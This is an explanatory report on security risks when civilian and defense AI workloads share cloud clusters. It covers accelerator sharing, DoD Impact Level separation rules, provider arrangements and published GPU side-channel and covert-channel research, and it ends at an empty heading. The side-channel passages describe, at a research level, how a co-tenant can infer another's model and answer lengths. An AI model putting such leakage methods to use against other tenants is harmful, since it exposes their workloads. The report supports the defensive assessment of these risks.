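# Security risks when civilian and defense AI workloads share the same clusters

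## How AI clusters are shared between civilian and defense users

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software from a provider over a network. Customers who share a provider's infrastructure are called tenants. Two tenants are in co-tenancy when they use the same resource, whether that is a single chip or the administrative system for the whole cloud. Large AI models need many specialized chips, and only a few companies rent them out at scale, so the US Department of Defense (DoD) increasingly buys its AI computing from the same suppliers as banks, hospitals and software firms.

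The DoD already uses these suppliers heavily. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had joined, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. About three weeks later, the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Other defense customers rent computing power directly and run their own programs on it. In either case, the security question is what one tenant can learn about another, or do to it, through the resources they share. The answer depends first on how closely they share those resources.

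### The parts of a cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of computers connected to work on one problem. Accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation, do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU. Each accelerator has fast memory mounted beside the processor, from tens of gigabytes to a few hundred. While a model runs, this memory holds its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the data it is processing. For a language model, the memory also holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. Most of what a spy might want therefore passes through accelerator memory.

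Accelerators sit in host machines, which are servers with their own main processor, main memory and network cards. A host commonly holds eight accelerators. Many models are too large for a single chip. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, more than twelve times the 80 gigabytes of memory on one widely used NVIDIA GPU. Such a model must be split across many chips, which continually exchange partial results over the cluster's very fast internal network. This network often lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Separate storage systems hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals during training in case of a crash.

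A software scheduler assigns jobs to free machines and queues jobs that have to wait. The control plane is the set of systems that create, configure and manage cloud resources. It opens accounts, starts and stops machines, issues encryption keys and records each user's permissions. Tenants' jobs run on machines outside the control plane, but anyone who controls it also controls those machines. The provider's staff do most of their work through the control plane.

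Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can learn the information. Integrity means that only people with permission can change data and programs, so a tenant that alters a few of its neighbor's model weights has broken integrity even if it never reads them. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Confidentiality is the broadest of the three because information can escape without anyone opening a file. A side channel leaks information unintentionally through timing, contention or another physical effect of a computation, for example when one program's slowdown reveals that another is busy.

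### Five degrees of sharing

The degrees of sharing below run from the closest physical contact to the loosest, but looser sharing is not necessarily safer. Two programs on one chip can harm only each other, while a fault in a control plane can expose every customer of a cloud.

Two tenants share the most when they use the same accelerator, which a provider can arrange in several ways. Under time-slicing, programs take rapid turns using the whole chip while all their data stays in its memory. Plain time-slicing does not guarantee each program a share of memory, and one program's crash can take down the others. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA hardware feature, divides the chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units, memory and cache. Virtual GPUs depend on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual machines. Each virtual machine gets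 what appears to be its own GPU, with a fixed amount of memory, but the physical chip is either time-sliced or partitioned by MIG.

Even MIG partitions share a power supply and a connection to the host. A tenant on the same chip could in principle infer its neighbor's activity from small delays in its own work. If the system failed to wipe memory between users, a tenant could read data the previous one left there. It might also corrupt the neighbor's data by disturbing memory cells next to its own, or use so much of the shared capacity that the neighbor has too little.

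In a more separated arrangement, each tenant has its own accelerators but shares a host. Two customers who each take four of a server's eight GPUs still share the main processor, main memory and network cards, with one layer of software separating them. That layer may be a hypervisor or, if the provider runs customers in containers, just the host's operating system. Containers are packaged programs that share the host's operating system kernel. Engineers generally consider them weaker isolation because a kernel offers programs far more functions than a hypervisor does, which leaves more places for a flaw. Even without breaking through the isolation layer, a tenant can observe contention for the processor and memory. A tenant who does break through may reach everything the host can reach, including the other customer's accelerators. A host failure also takes both customers down. Renting the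 whole machine avoids sharing it with another current tenant, but the new tenant still relies on the provider to have cleaned the memory and the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, after the previous tenant's use.

Tenants on separate hosts usually still share a network and storage. Encryption hides the content of their traffic but not its presence or volume. A tenant whose own transfers slow down also learns something about its neighbors' load, and it could cause congestion deliberately. In shared storage, a single wrong permission can expose a checkpoint, and with it the entire model.

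Two tenants can also share no machines but depend on the same control plane and staff. An ordinary user in this arrangement sees very little of other tenants, perhaps only that a region has run out of capacity. The exposure comes from faults and stolen credentials. Someone who takes over an administrator's account could copy both tenants' disks, change their permissions or switch off their machines.

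In the loosest form of sharing, civilian and defense users share a model service. They send text to a model and get text back, but don't run their own programs on the provider's machines. If they use the same running copies of the model, their requests may pass through the same accelerators moments apart, and one user might learn something about another from response times or degrade the service with heavy demand. Installing a second copy of the model on separate machines removes these risks, but any defect that someone planted in the weights would remain because both copies have the same weights.

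### Where real arrangements fall

Google has documented the closest sharing between civilian and defense customers. It holds approval at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Department of Defense's grade for its more sensitive unclassified data, and defense customers use the IL5 service through a product named Assured Workloads. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, Assured Workloads runs in the same data centers as Google's public cloud and has no separate physical infrastructure. Software keeps the customers apart. When Google introduced the design, Johnson and Callaway (2021) wrote in *Software-Defined community cloud* that it isolates low-level resources such as hypervisors and blocks of storage "both logically and cryptographically".

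Civilian and defense users therefore share the buildings, and they appear to share much of the administrative systems as well. According to Google Cloud's *Data Boundary for Impact Level 5 (IL5)*, a defense customer can manage its IL5 resources through the ordinary Google Cloud console or a separate "jurisdictional" one. BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, does not stop a project outside the IL5 boundary from querying a dataset inside it, so customers are responsible for keeping queries within the boundary. Support staff are less fully shared, because Google routes IL5 support cases to US persons located in the United States.

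Google's public documents do not settle whether a defense tenant's virtual machine can run on the same host or accelerator as a civilian tenant's. Palmer and Manfra (2022), in *Announcing Google Cloud support for Impact Level 5 (IL5) workloads*, wrote that the government's assessment covered physical, logical and cryptographic isolation, but they did not describe what the physical controls separate. Sharing matters because some attacks work only when the attacker and target are on the same chip.

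It is less clear than Google's advertising suggests that defense customers can use TPUs for IL5 work. Sembower (2023), in *Additional IL5 services available for the DoD with Google Assured Workloads*, promoted 29 data centers where customers could run IL5 work, including a very large machine learning hub equipped with TPU v4 chips. The presence of TPUs at a site does not establish that IL5 customers can use them. The ten accredited services in the same announcement include no TPU service. Cloud TPU, the product through which customers rent the chips, is also missing from Google's current list of supported IL5 products and from the Google Cloud scope list of July 2026. It appears in Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads release notes* for March 2026, but under the package for federal tax data. IL5 customers might still be able to use TPUs through Compute Engine, Kubernetes Engine or the managed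 training service, which are all on the IL5 list and give Google's commercial customers access to the chips.

Defense users may also use TPUs without renting them. Google added generative AI to its IL5 package in September 2025, and it trains and runs its Gemini models mostly on TPUs in the commercial cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. The chips that run Gemini at IL5 are not publicly known.

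GenAI.mil is a shared model service, which puts it at the loose end of the scale. It began with Gemini, and the DoD added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over contract terms kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. The models are modified versions of the public ones, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The platform is for unclassified work, and *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) distinguishes it from the classified AI that the department is developing for combat operations.

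It is much less clear how separate the machines behind GenAI.mil are. OpenAI writes in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its version runs in "authorized government cloud infrastructure", that data stay isolated in the government environment, and that it does not train its public or commercial models on them. OpenAI does not name the cloud or specify the degree to which the hardware is dedicated. The launch notice from the DoD, which now calls itself the Department of War, gives the accreditation level but no information about hosting. OpenAI offers its programming interface at IL5 in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for government, and a self-hosted ChatGPT Gov on Microsoft's cloud, but neither offer is evidence of what GenAI.mil runs on. The only thing that civilian and military users of ChatGPT are known to share is the family of models.

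When Microsoft first opened OpenAI's models to government customers, the models ran only in its commercial cloud. Agencies called them from the separate government cloud over a purpose-built connection, according to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*. The agencies' own data and programs stayed in a government facility, while the model ran in a commercial one. Separating a facility therefore protects only the part of a workload that stays inside it.

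Control planes can span facilities in a similar way. Parallel Works, which grew out of Argonne National Laboratory, sells a single IL5-approved control plane for both AWS GovCloud and the DoD's own supercomputing centers. In AIwire's *Parallel Works Unveils ACTIVATE High Security Platform, Secures Key DoD Accreditation*, the company's chief executive says the DoD's supercomputing program offers the control plane to other agencies as a shared service, while other customers can set up dedicated copies.

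Providers host classified work in separate facilities that use commercial technology. AWS has had a government region since 2011 and a region cut off from outside networks since 2014, according to Amazon. In 2026 it opened its Secret-level cloud to private contractors under the name AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it, over a private network connection to the Secret-East Region. Contractors there work on what Amazon calls "the same classified infrastructure trusted by the Department of War". AWS lists intelligence agencies, the DoD, federal civilian agencies and the defense industry as users of the Secret Cloud. The facility therefore excludes the general public but still has many tenants, including civilian agencies and companies competing for the same contracts. Amazon does not say whether two tenants can share a host or an accelerator. It describes its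 Top Secret cloud as having "complete physical and network isolation", but that phrase refers to the boundary around the whole cloud, not to which tenants share hardware inside it.

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI developers, is also bringing its commercial platform to classified work, in collaboration with the defense contractor Leidos. Leidos (2026) announced the collaboration on July 30. According to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, the platform will run inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed spaces where the government stores and analyzes classified intelligence, and Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. It is not public whether the same engineers maintain both the commercial and classified versions, or how software updates reach the classified one.

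Google also keeps Secret data out of its public data centers, using a separate product that has no connection to outside networks. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists GPU-equipped servers among the product's components approved at that level. Google Cloud says an installation starts at three racks and can grow to hundreds. The DoD has also agreed to use commercial models on classified networks, first with OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 and later with Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

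### Why defense users share, and what they bring with them

The most obvious reason for civilian and defense users to share AI clusters is cost. An idle accelerator costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, and demand for AI computing comes in bursts. Suppose two organizations each need 1,000 accelerators at their peak and 300 on an average day. They would need 2,000 if they bought separately, but could share little more than 1,300 if their peaks seldom coincided. Cloud providers pool demand this way across thousands of customers.

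Approval is also expensive. AIwire estimated that building one's own IL5 environment costs millions of dollars and takes eighteen months or more before a project can begin work. Parallel Works spent nearly three years on its accreditation. Google adds 20 percent to the bill for the tier that includes its IL5 controls. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) noted that defense contractors with classified programs have historically had to build and maintain their own infrastructure. Amazon says its Secret Cloud cuts the wait for a new environment from months to days. These figures come largely from companies with a commercial interest, but it is believable that separate facilities add expense and delay, since each needs its own hardware, paperwork and cleared staff.

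Johnson and Callaway argued that new hardware reaches a software-defined government cloud sooner than a physically separate one, and the state of Google's classified service supports this. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported in 2026 that the service had relatively little infrastructure inside its accredited boundary to run classified workloads at scale, and no TPUs there yet. Government purchases are growing. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the two companies plan federal "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs. The 2 million GPUs in the title are twenty times that number, which suggests that most new accelerators will be on the civilian side.

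A defense tenant changes the risk to a shared cluster because it attracts foreign intelligence services. Most cloud customers worry about criminals, who give up when an attack costs more than it returns. An intelligence service can work on one target for years and spend far more than the stolen data would sell for. In a public cloud, it can also become a tenant itself by opening an account through a front company.

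Such an adversary can also exploit leaks that would hardly matter to a commercial tenant. Armies have long used traffic analysis to draw conclusions from the volume and timing of messages without reading them, and the same reasoning applies to computing. If a unit's use of a cluster triples overnight, an observer who can tell that the load belongs to that unit learns that something is under way, even if all the data is encrypted. Attributing the load is the most difficult step, and a large cloud with many customers partly hides whose load it is. Unclassified work can also reveal sensitive information. The DoD lists planning and logistics among the uses of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and a pattern of logistics queries could point to a movement of forces before any classified document does.

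Civilian tenants bear part of this risk. An intelligence service that breaks into a provider's control plane to reach a military customer also reaches the hospitals and banks that it serves. A provider that has to give the military priority in a crisis will take capacity from other customers. Unless the contract addresses this in advance, civilian customers may learn of the arrangement only when their own workloads stop.

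## What government cloud rules require of shared hardware

Federal rules limit which civilian tenants may share hardware with a defense workload, and the limits tighten as the data becomes more sensitive. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which approves cloud services for the DoD, writes the main rules. Providers must meet its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), whose Version 1, Release 2 (V1R2) came out on January 30, 2025. A companion document, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), covers "mission owners", the DoD offices and programs that put their systems in a cloud.

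### Who approves a cloud service and who accepts the risk

Approval begins with FedRAMP, a program that lets federal agencies reuse one security assessment of a commercial cloud instead of each commissioning its own. The provider hires an accredited independent assessor to check the service against a list of controls, which are individual safeguards or procedures. The controls come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog that addresses threats ranging from human error to foreign intelligence services. If the service passes, FedRAMP certifies it.

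Each agency still has to decide whether to use a cloud service that FedRAMP has certified. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, many people inside and outside government mistook the older term, "FedRAMP authorization", for a risk acceptance that covered every agency. The program now issues a "certification" instead.

The DoD accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization without further assessment for its least sensitive data, at Impact Level 2 (IL2). At higher levels, a DoD organization must sponsor the service, and the assessor also tests extra controls called FedRAMP+. DISA's staff review the assessor's report and write an overall judgment of the risk, and DISA's authorizing official then decides whether to grant the service a provisional authorization.

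A provisional authorization covers one service, not the provider's other products or the data center building. A company that runs its software on someone else's cloud needs its own authorization, and may lose it if the underlying cloud loses authorization. This includes an AI company that sells the DoD a model service running on rented machines.

The mission owner's authorizing official gives the last approval. This official reviews DISA's findings, considers how the particular system will use the cloud, and grants an authority to operate. Without that authority, the system may not run, even on a cloud that DISA has approved.

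The assessor reports on risk but accepts none, and FedRAMP accepts none on behalf of other agencies. DISA makes what its guide calls a "provisional or partial" acceptance. It judges that the service is secure enough for DoD data of a given sensitivity and, from IL4 upward, that the service may connect to DoD networks. The mission owner's official accepts the remaining risk, including any weaknesses that the system inherits from the provider. When a mission owner rents computing power, the provider is responsible for the hardware and hypervisors, so the official accepts the risk of a shared accelerator without controlling it.

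An official who finds that risk too high can ask for further safeguards and have them written into the contract. Availability requirements usually have to be added this way, because DISA evaluates availability only against FedRAMP's baseline. A mission owner that needs guaranteed capacity in a crisis has to contract for it. The contract also determines what the provider may do with DoD data.

No comparable official represents civilian tenants. DISA assesses the risk that other tenants pose to the DoD, but the process doesn't require anyone to assess the risk that a military tenant poses to other tenants.

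The whole chain of approvals depends on what the provider discloses at the start. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that federal reviewers complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive information as it moved between servers. FedRAMP approved the product even though the reviewers could not vouch for its security. DISA reuses FedRAMP's documents, so such a gap can carry over into a defense approval. DISA could still catch it because it also evaluates proprietary material from the provider, and its guide warns that civilian agencies may have accepted risks the DoD should not.

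Australia divides the work similarly. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cloud Assessment and Authorisation* (2021), assessors from IRAP, a government-run registration program, examine the provider, and the customer then decides whether the cloud fits its risk tolerance. The assessors examine the company separately from its individual services. Any government body considering the provider can receive the same assessment report, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020). The centre acknowledges that cloud technology changes so quickly that it "resists traditional point-in-time assessments".

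### What each Impact Level allows tenants to share

A mission owner chooses an Impact Level based on how sensitive its information is and how much harm a breach would do. There is no Level 1 or 3 because DISA merged them into Levels 2 and 4, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026). The table below refers to controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. It also refers to national security systems, which are government systems used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. Some of these systems are unclassified.

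| Impact Level | Data | Permitted co-tenants | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | Anyone, including companies and the public | Whatever FedRAMP Moderate requires; the DoD assesses nothing more |
| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | Federal, state, local and tribal governments and companies that support them; in some cases other companies | Strong virtual separation through encryption or access controls, with monitoring |
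| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | DoD and federal agencies, including contractors running systems for them | Logical separation among these tenants; physical separation from all others |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | DoD and federal agencies, including contractors running Secret systems for them | As at IL5, plus dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work |

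DISA allows IL2 services on any type of cloud, including public ones, so a defense workload at IL2 may run beside that of any company or person with an account. Vendors' summaries sometimes get this wrong. Knox Systems, for example, writes that IL2 requires physical separation from non-federal tenants.

IL4 is the highest level at which the rules clearly allow the DoD to share a server with a commercial customer. The provider must show that one customer cannot reach another's data, virtual network or virtual machines on the same hardware, and it must monitor for attempts to do so. Because police or a court may seize a civilian customer's data from a storage device that also holds DoD data, the rule also requires the provider to be able to hand over either set of data without releasing the other. Encrypting each customer's data under its own keys largely solves that problem, but it does much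 less to stop a customer from learning something about another by measuring delays on a shared chip.

At IL5, the rules require federal government workloads to run on hardware physically separate from that of non-federal customers. Federal agencies may share a server with only software separating them, even agencies as different as the Army and the State Department. Contractors may also use this hardware when they operate a system on an agency's behalf, but not for their general corporate computing. Two competing defense companies could therefore share a server.

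For Secret data, too, DISA requires only logical separation between tenants. An IL6 service must be a closed environment in an approved building, with its own processing, storage and management systems, but a Secret workload inside it has no automatic right to its own server or accelerator. DISA also expects an IL6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial one, so a flaw in the commercial version may well exist in the classified version, although an attacker would find it much harder to reach there.

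Few companies can enter this market quickly. The government clears a facility only after a classified contract is in place, so a provider without one cannot obtain an IL6 authorization.

### The conflict over Impact Level 5

The V1R2 guide is inconsistent about whether IL5 requires physical separation. Section 5.2.2, which introduces the separation rules, states that the guide "enables logical separation, and not necessarily physical separation" between the DoD's unclassified services and non-DoD cloud infrastructure at Levels 2, 4 and 5. Section 5.2.2.3, which covers only IL5, requires physical separation from every tenant outside the DoD and the federal government, including state and local governments and the public.

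The two passages agree if "non-DoD" in the general statement means other federal agencies, since IL5 requires only logical separation from those. But the statement also covers IL2 and IL4, where other tenants can be commercial, so "non-DoD" would need a wider meaning at those levels than at IL5, which DISA seems unlikely to have intended.

A common way to resolve such conflicts is to let the specific rule override the general one. The IL5 section is more specific and requires physical separation, while the general statement only describes what the guide makes possible. This looks like the better reading, and under it a commercial customer is not allowed to share IL5 hardware.

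According to a note in the IL5 section, DISA is reviewing the section in coordination with the National Security Agency to reflect CNSSP-32, and will update it in a quarterly release. CNSSP-32 is a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body responsible for the security of those systems. V1R2 already relies on the policy for one requirement, that unclassified national security systems meet at least the FedRAMP High baseline. The note does not indicate whether the review will loosen or tighten the separation rule.

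DISA defines infrastructure as the servers, the storage, the network connecting them, and the systems and networks the provider uses to manage them. The building counts for separation purposes only at IL6, so an IL5 server may stand in the same hall as a commercial one. But if the physical separation rule covers everything in the definition, IL5 tenants also need a separate internal network and separate management systems.

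DISA does not seem to apply the rule that strictly to management systems. Its guide lists several matters to review before granting an IL4 or IL5 authorization, including how far a service's management systems are integrated with the provider's corporate network or general commercial cloud. The guide gives no specifics on this point, so assessors have to judge how much of the control plane defense and commercial customers may share.

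### How Google and Microsoft meet the IL5 rule

Google's "software-defined community cloud" easily satisfies the general statement in Section 5.2.2, but Google has not published the facts needed to determine whether it satisfies the IL5 rule.

Google's cloud first has to qualify as a DoD private cloud or a federal community cloud, because only those are eligible for IL5. Johnson and Callaway based their case on the "project", Google's basic grouping of a customer's virtual machines, storage and other resources. Each project is isolated from other customers' projects by default. Google then applies common rules on data location, support staff and security to a set of projects, and the set becomes a community cloud. The guide's definitions help this argument, since they allow a private cloud to consist of "dedicated physical and/or virtual infrastructure".

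The requirement for physical separation from non-federal tenants is harder to meet with software. At IL5 it applies to servers but not to buildings, so Google can run IL5 workloads in a data center that also serves the public. Google meets the rule for servers if it runs IL5 virtual machines only on servers that no commercial customer is using. Mixing the two on the same server breaks the rule as ordinarily understood, however good Google's software is.

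Google's public settings suggest that it separates federal workloads logically, though it could still be reserving hosts for federal customers without disclosing it. Google Cloud lists "logical segmentation" among the main controls for IL4 and IL5. The IL5 package also requires customers to encrypt stored data with keys that they manage. Google Cloud disables local solid-state drives at IL5 because they cannot use such keys. It disables suspending a virtual machine for the same reason, as suspension writes the machine's memory to disk. The settings for running virtual machines do not require dedicated hosts, and confidential computing, which shields data while a program is using it, is optional.

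DISA's approval suggests that its assessors found the arrangement acceptable, but their reasons are not public, and Google may not release the authorization package. Google received its IL5 authorization in 2022, two years before DISA rewrote the guide, so the original decision relied on the old version. That version already favored physical separation. Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* reported that Release 4 of the old guide made higher authorization levels possible for services that offered it. Providers had to comply with the new guide by their next annual assessment, so DISA has presumably looked at Google's arrangement again.

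Microsoft takes the physical requirement more literally. Its *DoD IL5 overview* cites Section 5.2.2.3 and restates the requirement for physical separation from public, state and local tenants. An older Microsoft announcement described a stricter rule than the current guide does. It said IL5 required physical separation between DoD and non-DoD customers, which would have excluded civilian federal agencies as well.

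Microsoft offers two kinds of region for IL5 data. According to its *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*, the "US DoD" regions meet the IL5 rule because only the DoD uses them. The "US Gov" regions also serve state, local and tribal governments and some regulated companies, so certain services there need extra configuration before they can hold IL5 data. Both kinds of region use a network and an identity system separate from those of Microsoft's commercial cloud, so at least part of the control plane is separate too. Google, by contrast, lets IL5 customers use its ordinary console.

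In the US Gov regions, customers get physical separation at the level of individual servers. According to the consultancy Aprio, an IL5 virtual machine must either run on a host dedicated to one subscriber or be of a type large enough to occupy an entire host. Microsoft described the second method when it announced GPU virtual machines at IL5. A tenant that has the whole host also has every accelerator inside it. For stored IL5 data, Aprio writes that DISA accepts encryption under the customer's own keys as separation, so the disks may be shared.

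This makes the customer responsible for choosing the right machine. A mission owner that selects an ordinary virtual machine in a US Gov region could share a server with a state agency, which would breach the IL5 rule. A customer cannot make this mistake in the US DoD regions. Customers must also choose again as Microsoft retires old hardware and they have to move to new machine types.

Oracle also separates customers by region. It directs customers outside the DoD and the federal government to other government regions and relies on virtual separation within the defense region. Customers who want more isolation can choose dedicated servers.

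Johnson and Callaway reasonably object that operators who trust a physical perimeter may neglect the controls inside it. Those controls matter under DoD rules because federal tenants in an IL5 cloud are separated from one another only logically. But a physical perimeter does stop a foreign intelligence service from getting close to a target just by opening an account through a front company. In a federal-only region, the service would first have to compromise an agency or a contractor that already has access.

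### Later releases and FedRAMP's new classes

DISA has revised the guide several times since V1R2. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) dates Release 7 to June 30, 2026, although Knox Systems still described Release 6, from December 2025, as current in late August 2026. The InfusionPoints summary describes changes to personnel rules, facility rules and terminology, and the removal of expired transition dates, but reports no change to the separation rules. This is only weak evidence that the conflict over IL5 remains, because the summary concentrates on personnel and does not cover Releases 3 to 6. Neither company mentions the outcome of the CNSSP-32 review.

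The personnel changes could still affect how much defense and commercial customers share in a software-defined cloud, even if the text on separation stays the same. Under Release 7, provider staff with access to a system count as administrators, and from IL4 upward they need a Tier 3 background investigation, which the government also uses for Secret clearances. InfusionPoints warns that shared support queues, common tools and emergency access can bring many more engineers under the requirement. A provider that runs its defense and commercial services with one team may have to investigate much of that team or divide it.

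At about the same time, FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on July 4, 2026, replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with certification Classes A, B, C and D. FedRAMP wanted to keep people from confusing a commercial product's level with the Low, Moderate or High grade that agencies must give their own systems. The change doesn't rename the DoD's Impact Levels, which are a separate scale. But V1R2 generally builds IL4 on FedRAMP's Moderate baseline and IL5 and IL6 on its High baseline, so the DoD has to match its levels to the new classes.

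The new rules also change what a certificate guarantees. FedRAMP has withdrawn most of the specific values it used to set within controls and expects providers to choose their own. It no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. The DoD sets additional values for its higher levels, which should reduce the effect there. At IL2, where the DoD relies on FedRAMP's work, mission owners have more reason to check what the provider has decided.

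Enforcement of the new rules begins after January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under its older process, Rev5, on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated checks. According to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), most of the assessment of a simple cloud service can run continuously and automatically once assessors no longer require a written account of every control.

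### Whether the controls cover accelerator side channels

The control most relevant to shared chips is SC-4, which DISA cites at the end of its general separation section. SC-4 requires a system to prevent unauthorized or unintended transfers of information through shared resources. Its main purpose is to keep users from finding data that previous users left in memory. An assessor could reasonably apply this to accelerator memory and ask the provider to show that it wipes each chip between tenants.

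Timing leaks fit SC-4 less well. The catalog's explanatory text for SC-4 excludes covert channels, including timing channels, and leaves them to a separate control, SC-31. NIST's standard baselines omit SC-31, so a provider has to analyze covert channels only if another requirement adds that control. A side channel exploits similar physical effects but needs no cooperation from the victim. An assessor might apply SC-4 to such a leak because the transfer is unintended, or might exclude it as if it were a covert channel.

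The DoD's separation rules do not fill the gap. DISA's list of shared-cloud risks includes flaws in virtualization technology, external interfaces, programming interfaces and management systems, but not accelerators or side channels. The IL4 rule addresses one customer gaining access to another's data or machines, and the monitoring it requires is meant to detect unauthorized access. An attacker who only times their own workload doesn't gain that access, and logs would show the activity as normal use.

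The guide lets providers decide how to implement some controls and leaves the assessor to judge whether the result is appropriate, so an assessor could ask for laboratory measurements of a partitioned GPU, although the separation section does not require them. FedRAMP's automated checks could confirm that a customer has selected a dedicated host, because that setting is recorded. But measuring how much information leaks from one partition of a chip to another requires an experiment on that model of chip, and a new chip or driver could change the result.

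In practice, the rules reduce side-channel risk mainly by controlling which tenants can share hardware. At IL5 and IL6, physical separation should keep commercial customers off the accelerators that federal tenants use, provided that the cloud applies it to every server. Federal tenants may still share chips with one another. At IL2 and IL4, a mission owner may share an accelerator with a private company and must request a dedicated one if it wants to avoid sharing.

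## Information leaks between tenants on shared accelerators

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that one tenant on a shared accelerator can often tell when another is busy, which of several known models it is running and roughly how much text that model is processing. None of these hardware experiments recovered the text itself. Two software leaks, leftover memory and shared prompt caches, can expose text and are more serious in that respect.

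### How a neighbor's activity becomes visible

Programs on the same chip compete for shared parts such as memory, caches and data links. Each part can handle only so many requests at once, so when one program uses it heavily, the other waits slightly longer. An attacker can run a small task repeatedly and time each run. Slow runs suggest that the other program is using the shared part. The attacker never reads that program's data, so neither access controls nor encryption prevents the measurement.

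The pattern of delays can also show what the neighbor is doing. A language model first processes the whole prompt in a few long computations, then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in many short ones. The change between these phases often shows up in the delays, and the duration of the second phase indicates the length of the answer.

To identify programs, researchers usually run each candidate themselves, record the delays it causes, and train a classifier on the recordings. They then test whether the classifier can identify the program behind a new recording. A score of 94 percent with 20 candidates is far better than the 5 percent expected from guessing, but it only shows that the attacker can pick the right program from a list it has already studied. Several papers report F1 scores, which combine the share of identifications that are correct with the share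 of true cases the classifier finds. When every program has the same number of recordings, as in most of these tests, the F1 score is close to accuracy.

These are all side channels, in which the victim leaks information just by doing its work. In a covert channel, a program inside one tenant's system deliberately creates contention in a pattern that encodes a message, and a partner program in another tenant's system detects the delays. The attacker must already have planted a program in the victim's system, so a covert channel is mainly a way to get data out of a system whose network connections are blocked or closely watched. Researchers measure the speed of covert channels in bits per second.

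### Leaks through a divided cache

Researchers built covert channels out of GPU caches as early as 2017. The following year, a team that included two of the same researchers used GPU performance counters to identify websites and recover keystrokes, and NVIDIA restricted access to the counters in response. MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, stopped many of the older attacks but left some parts of the GPU shared. In 2023 researchers found that MIG on the A100's generation did not divide the last level of the address-translation cache, which stores recent lookups of where data sits in memory. NVIDIA says it fixed this in its next generation, Hopper. In 2024 *Veiled Pathways* described further channels between MIG partitions, including one that relied on changes in the memory's operating frequency.

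These attacks used parts that MIG left undivided. In *Behind Bars*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gu, Levine and colleagues tested the second-level cache of Hopper GPUs, which MIG does divide. They found that ordinary reads and writes in one partition did not push data out of another partition's cache. But whenever a program started a new piece of GPU work, the chip carried out an operation that keeps memory accesses in order. That operation slightly slowed certain reads in the other partitions.

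Gu and colleagues ran their main tests on an H100. They assumed that the attacker was an unprivileged user who had a separate partition on the victim's GPU and shared no data with the victim. The attacker could tell 20 language models apart with an average F1 score of 94.28 percent. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attacker could also determine the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time. As a covert channel, the leak carried up to 1.57 kilobits per second. With two other busy workloads on the chip, the maximum fell to between 0.77 and 0.93 kilobits per second.

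The result for answer length assumes that the victim processes one prompt at a time. Large services usually process prompts in batches, where an attacker could see the answer lengths but could not reliably match each one to a prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that customers with light workloads are the most likely to rent a partition and often process one prompt at a time. That seems plausible, so the most exposed tenant is probably a small office running its own model.

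The attacks also worked on an H200. On the older A100 and A30 GPUs, the covert channel worked but the side-channel attacks did not. Gu and colleagues informed NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs, but said its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation between partitions, which weakens the signal. The researchers could not test a similar partitioning feature on AMD's MI300X. AMD said it would advise customers to keep following established practice against side channels.

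### Leaks through memory migration on the GH200

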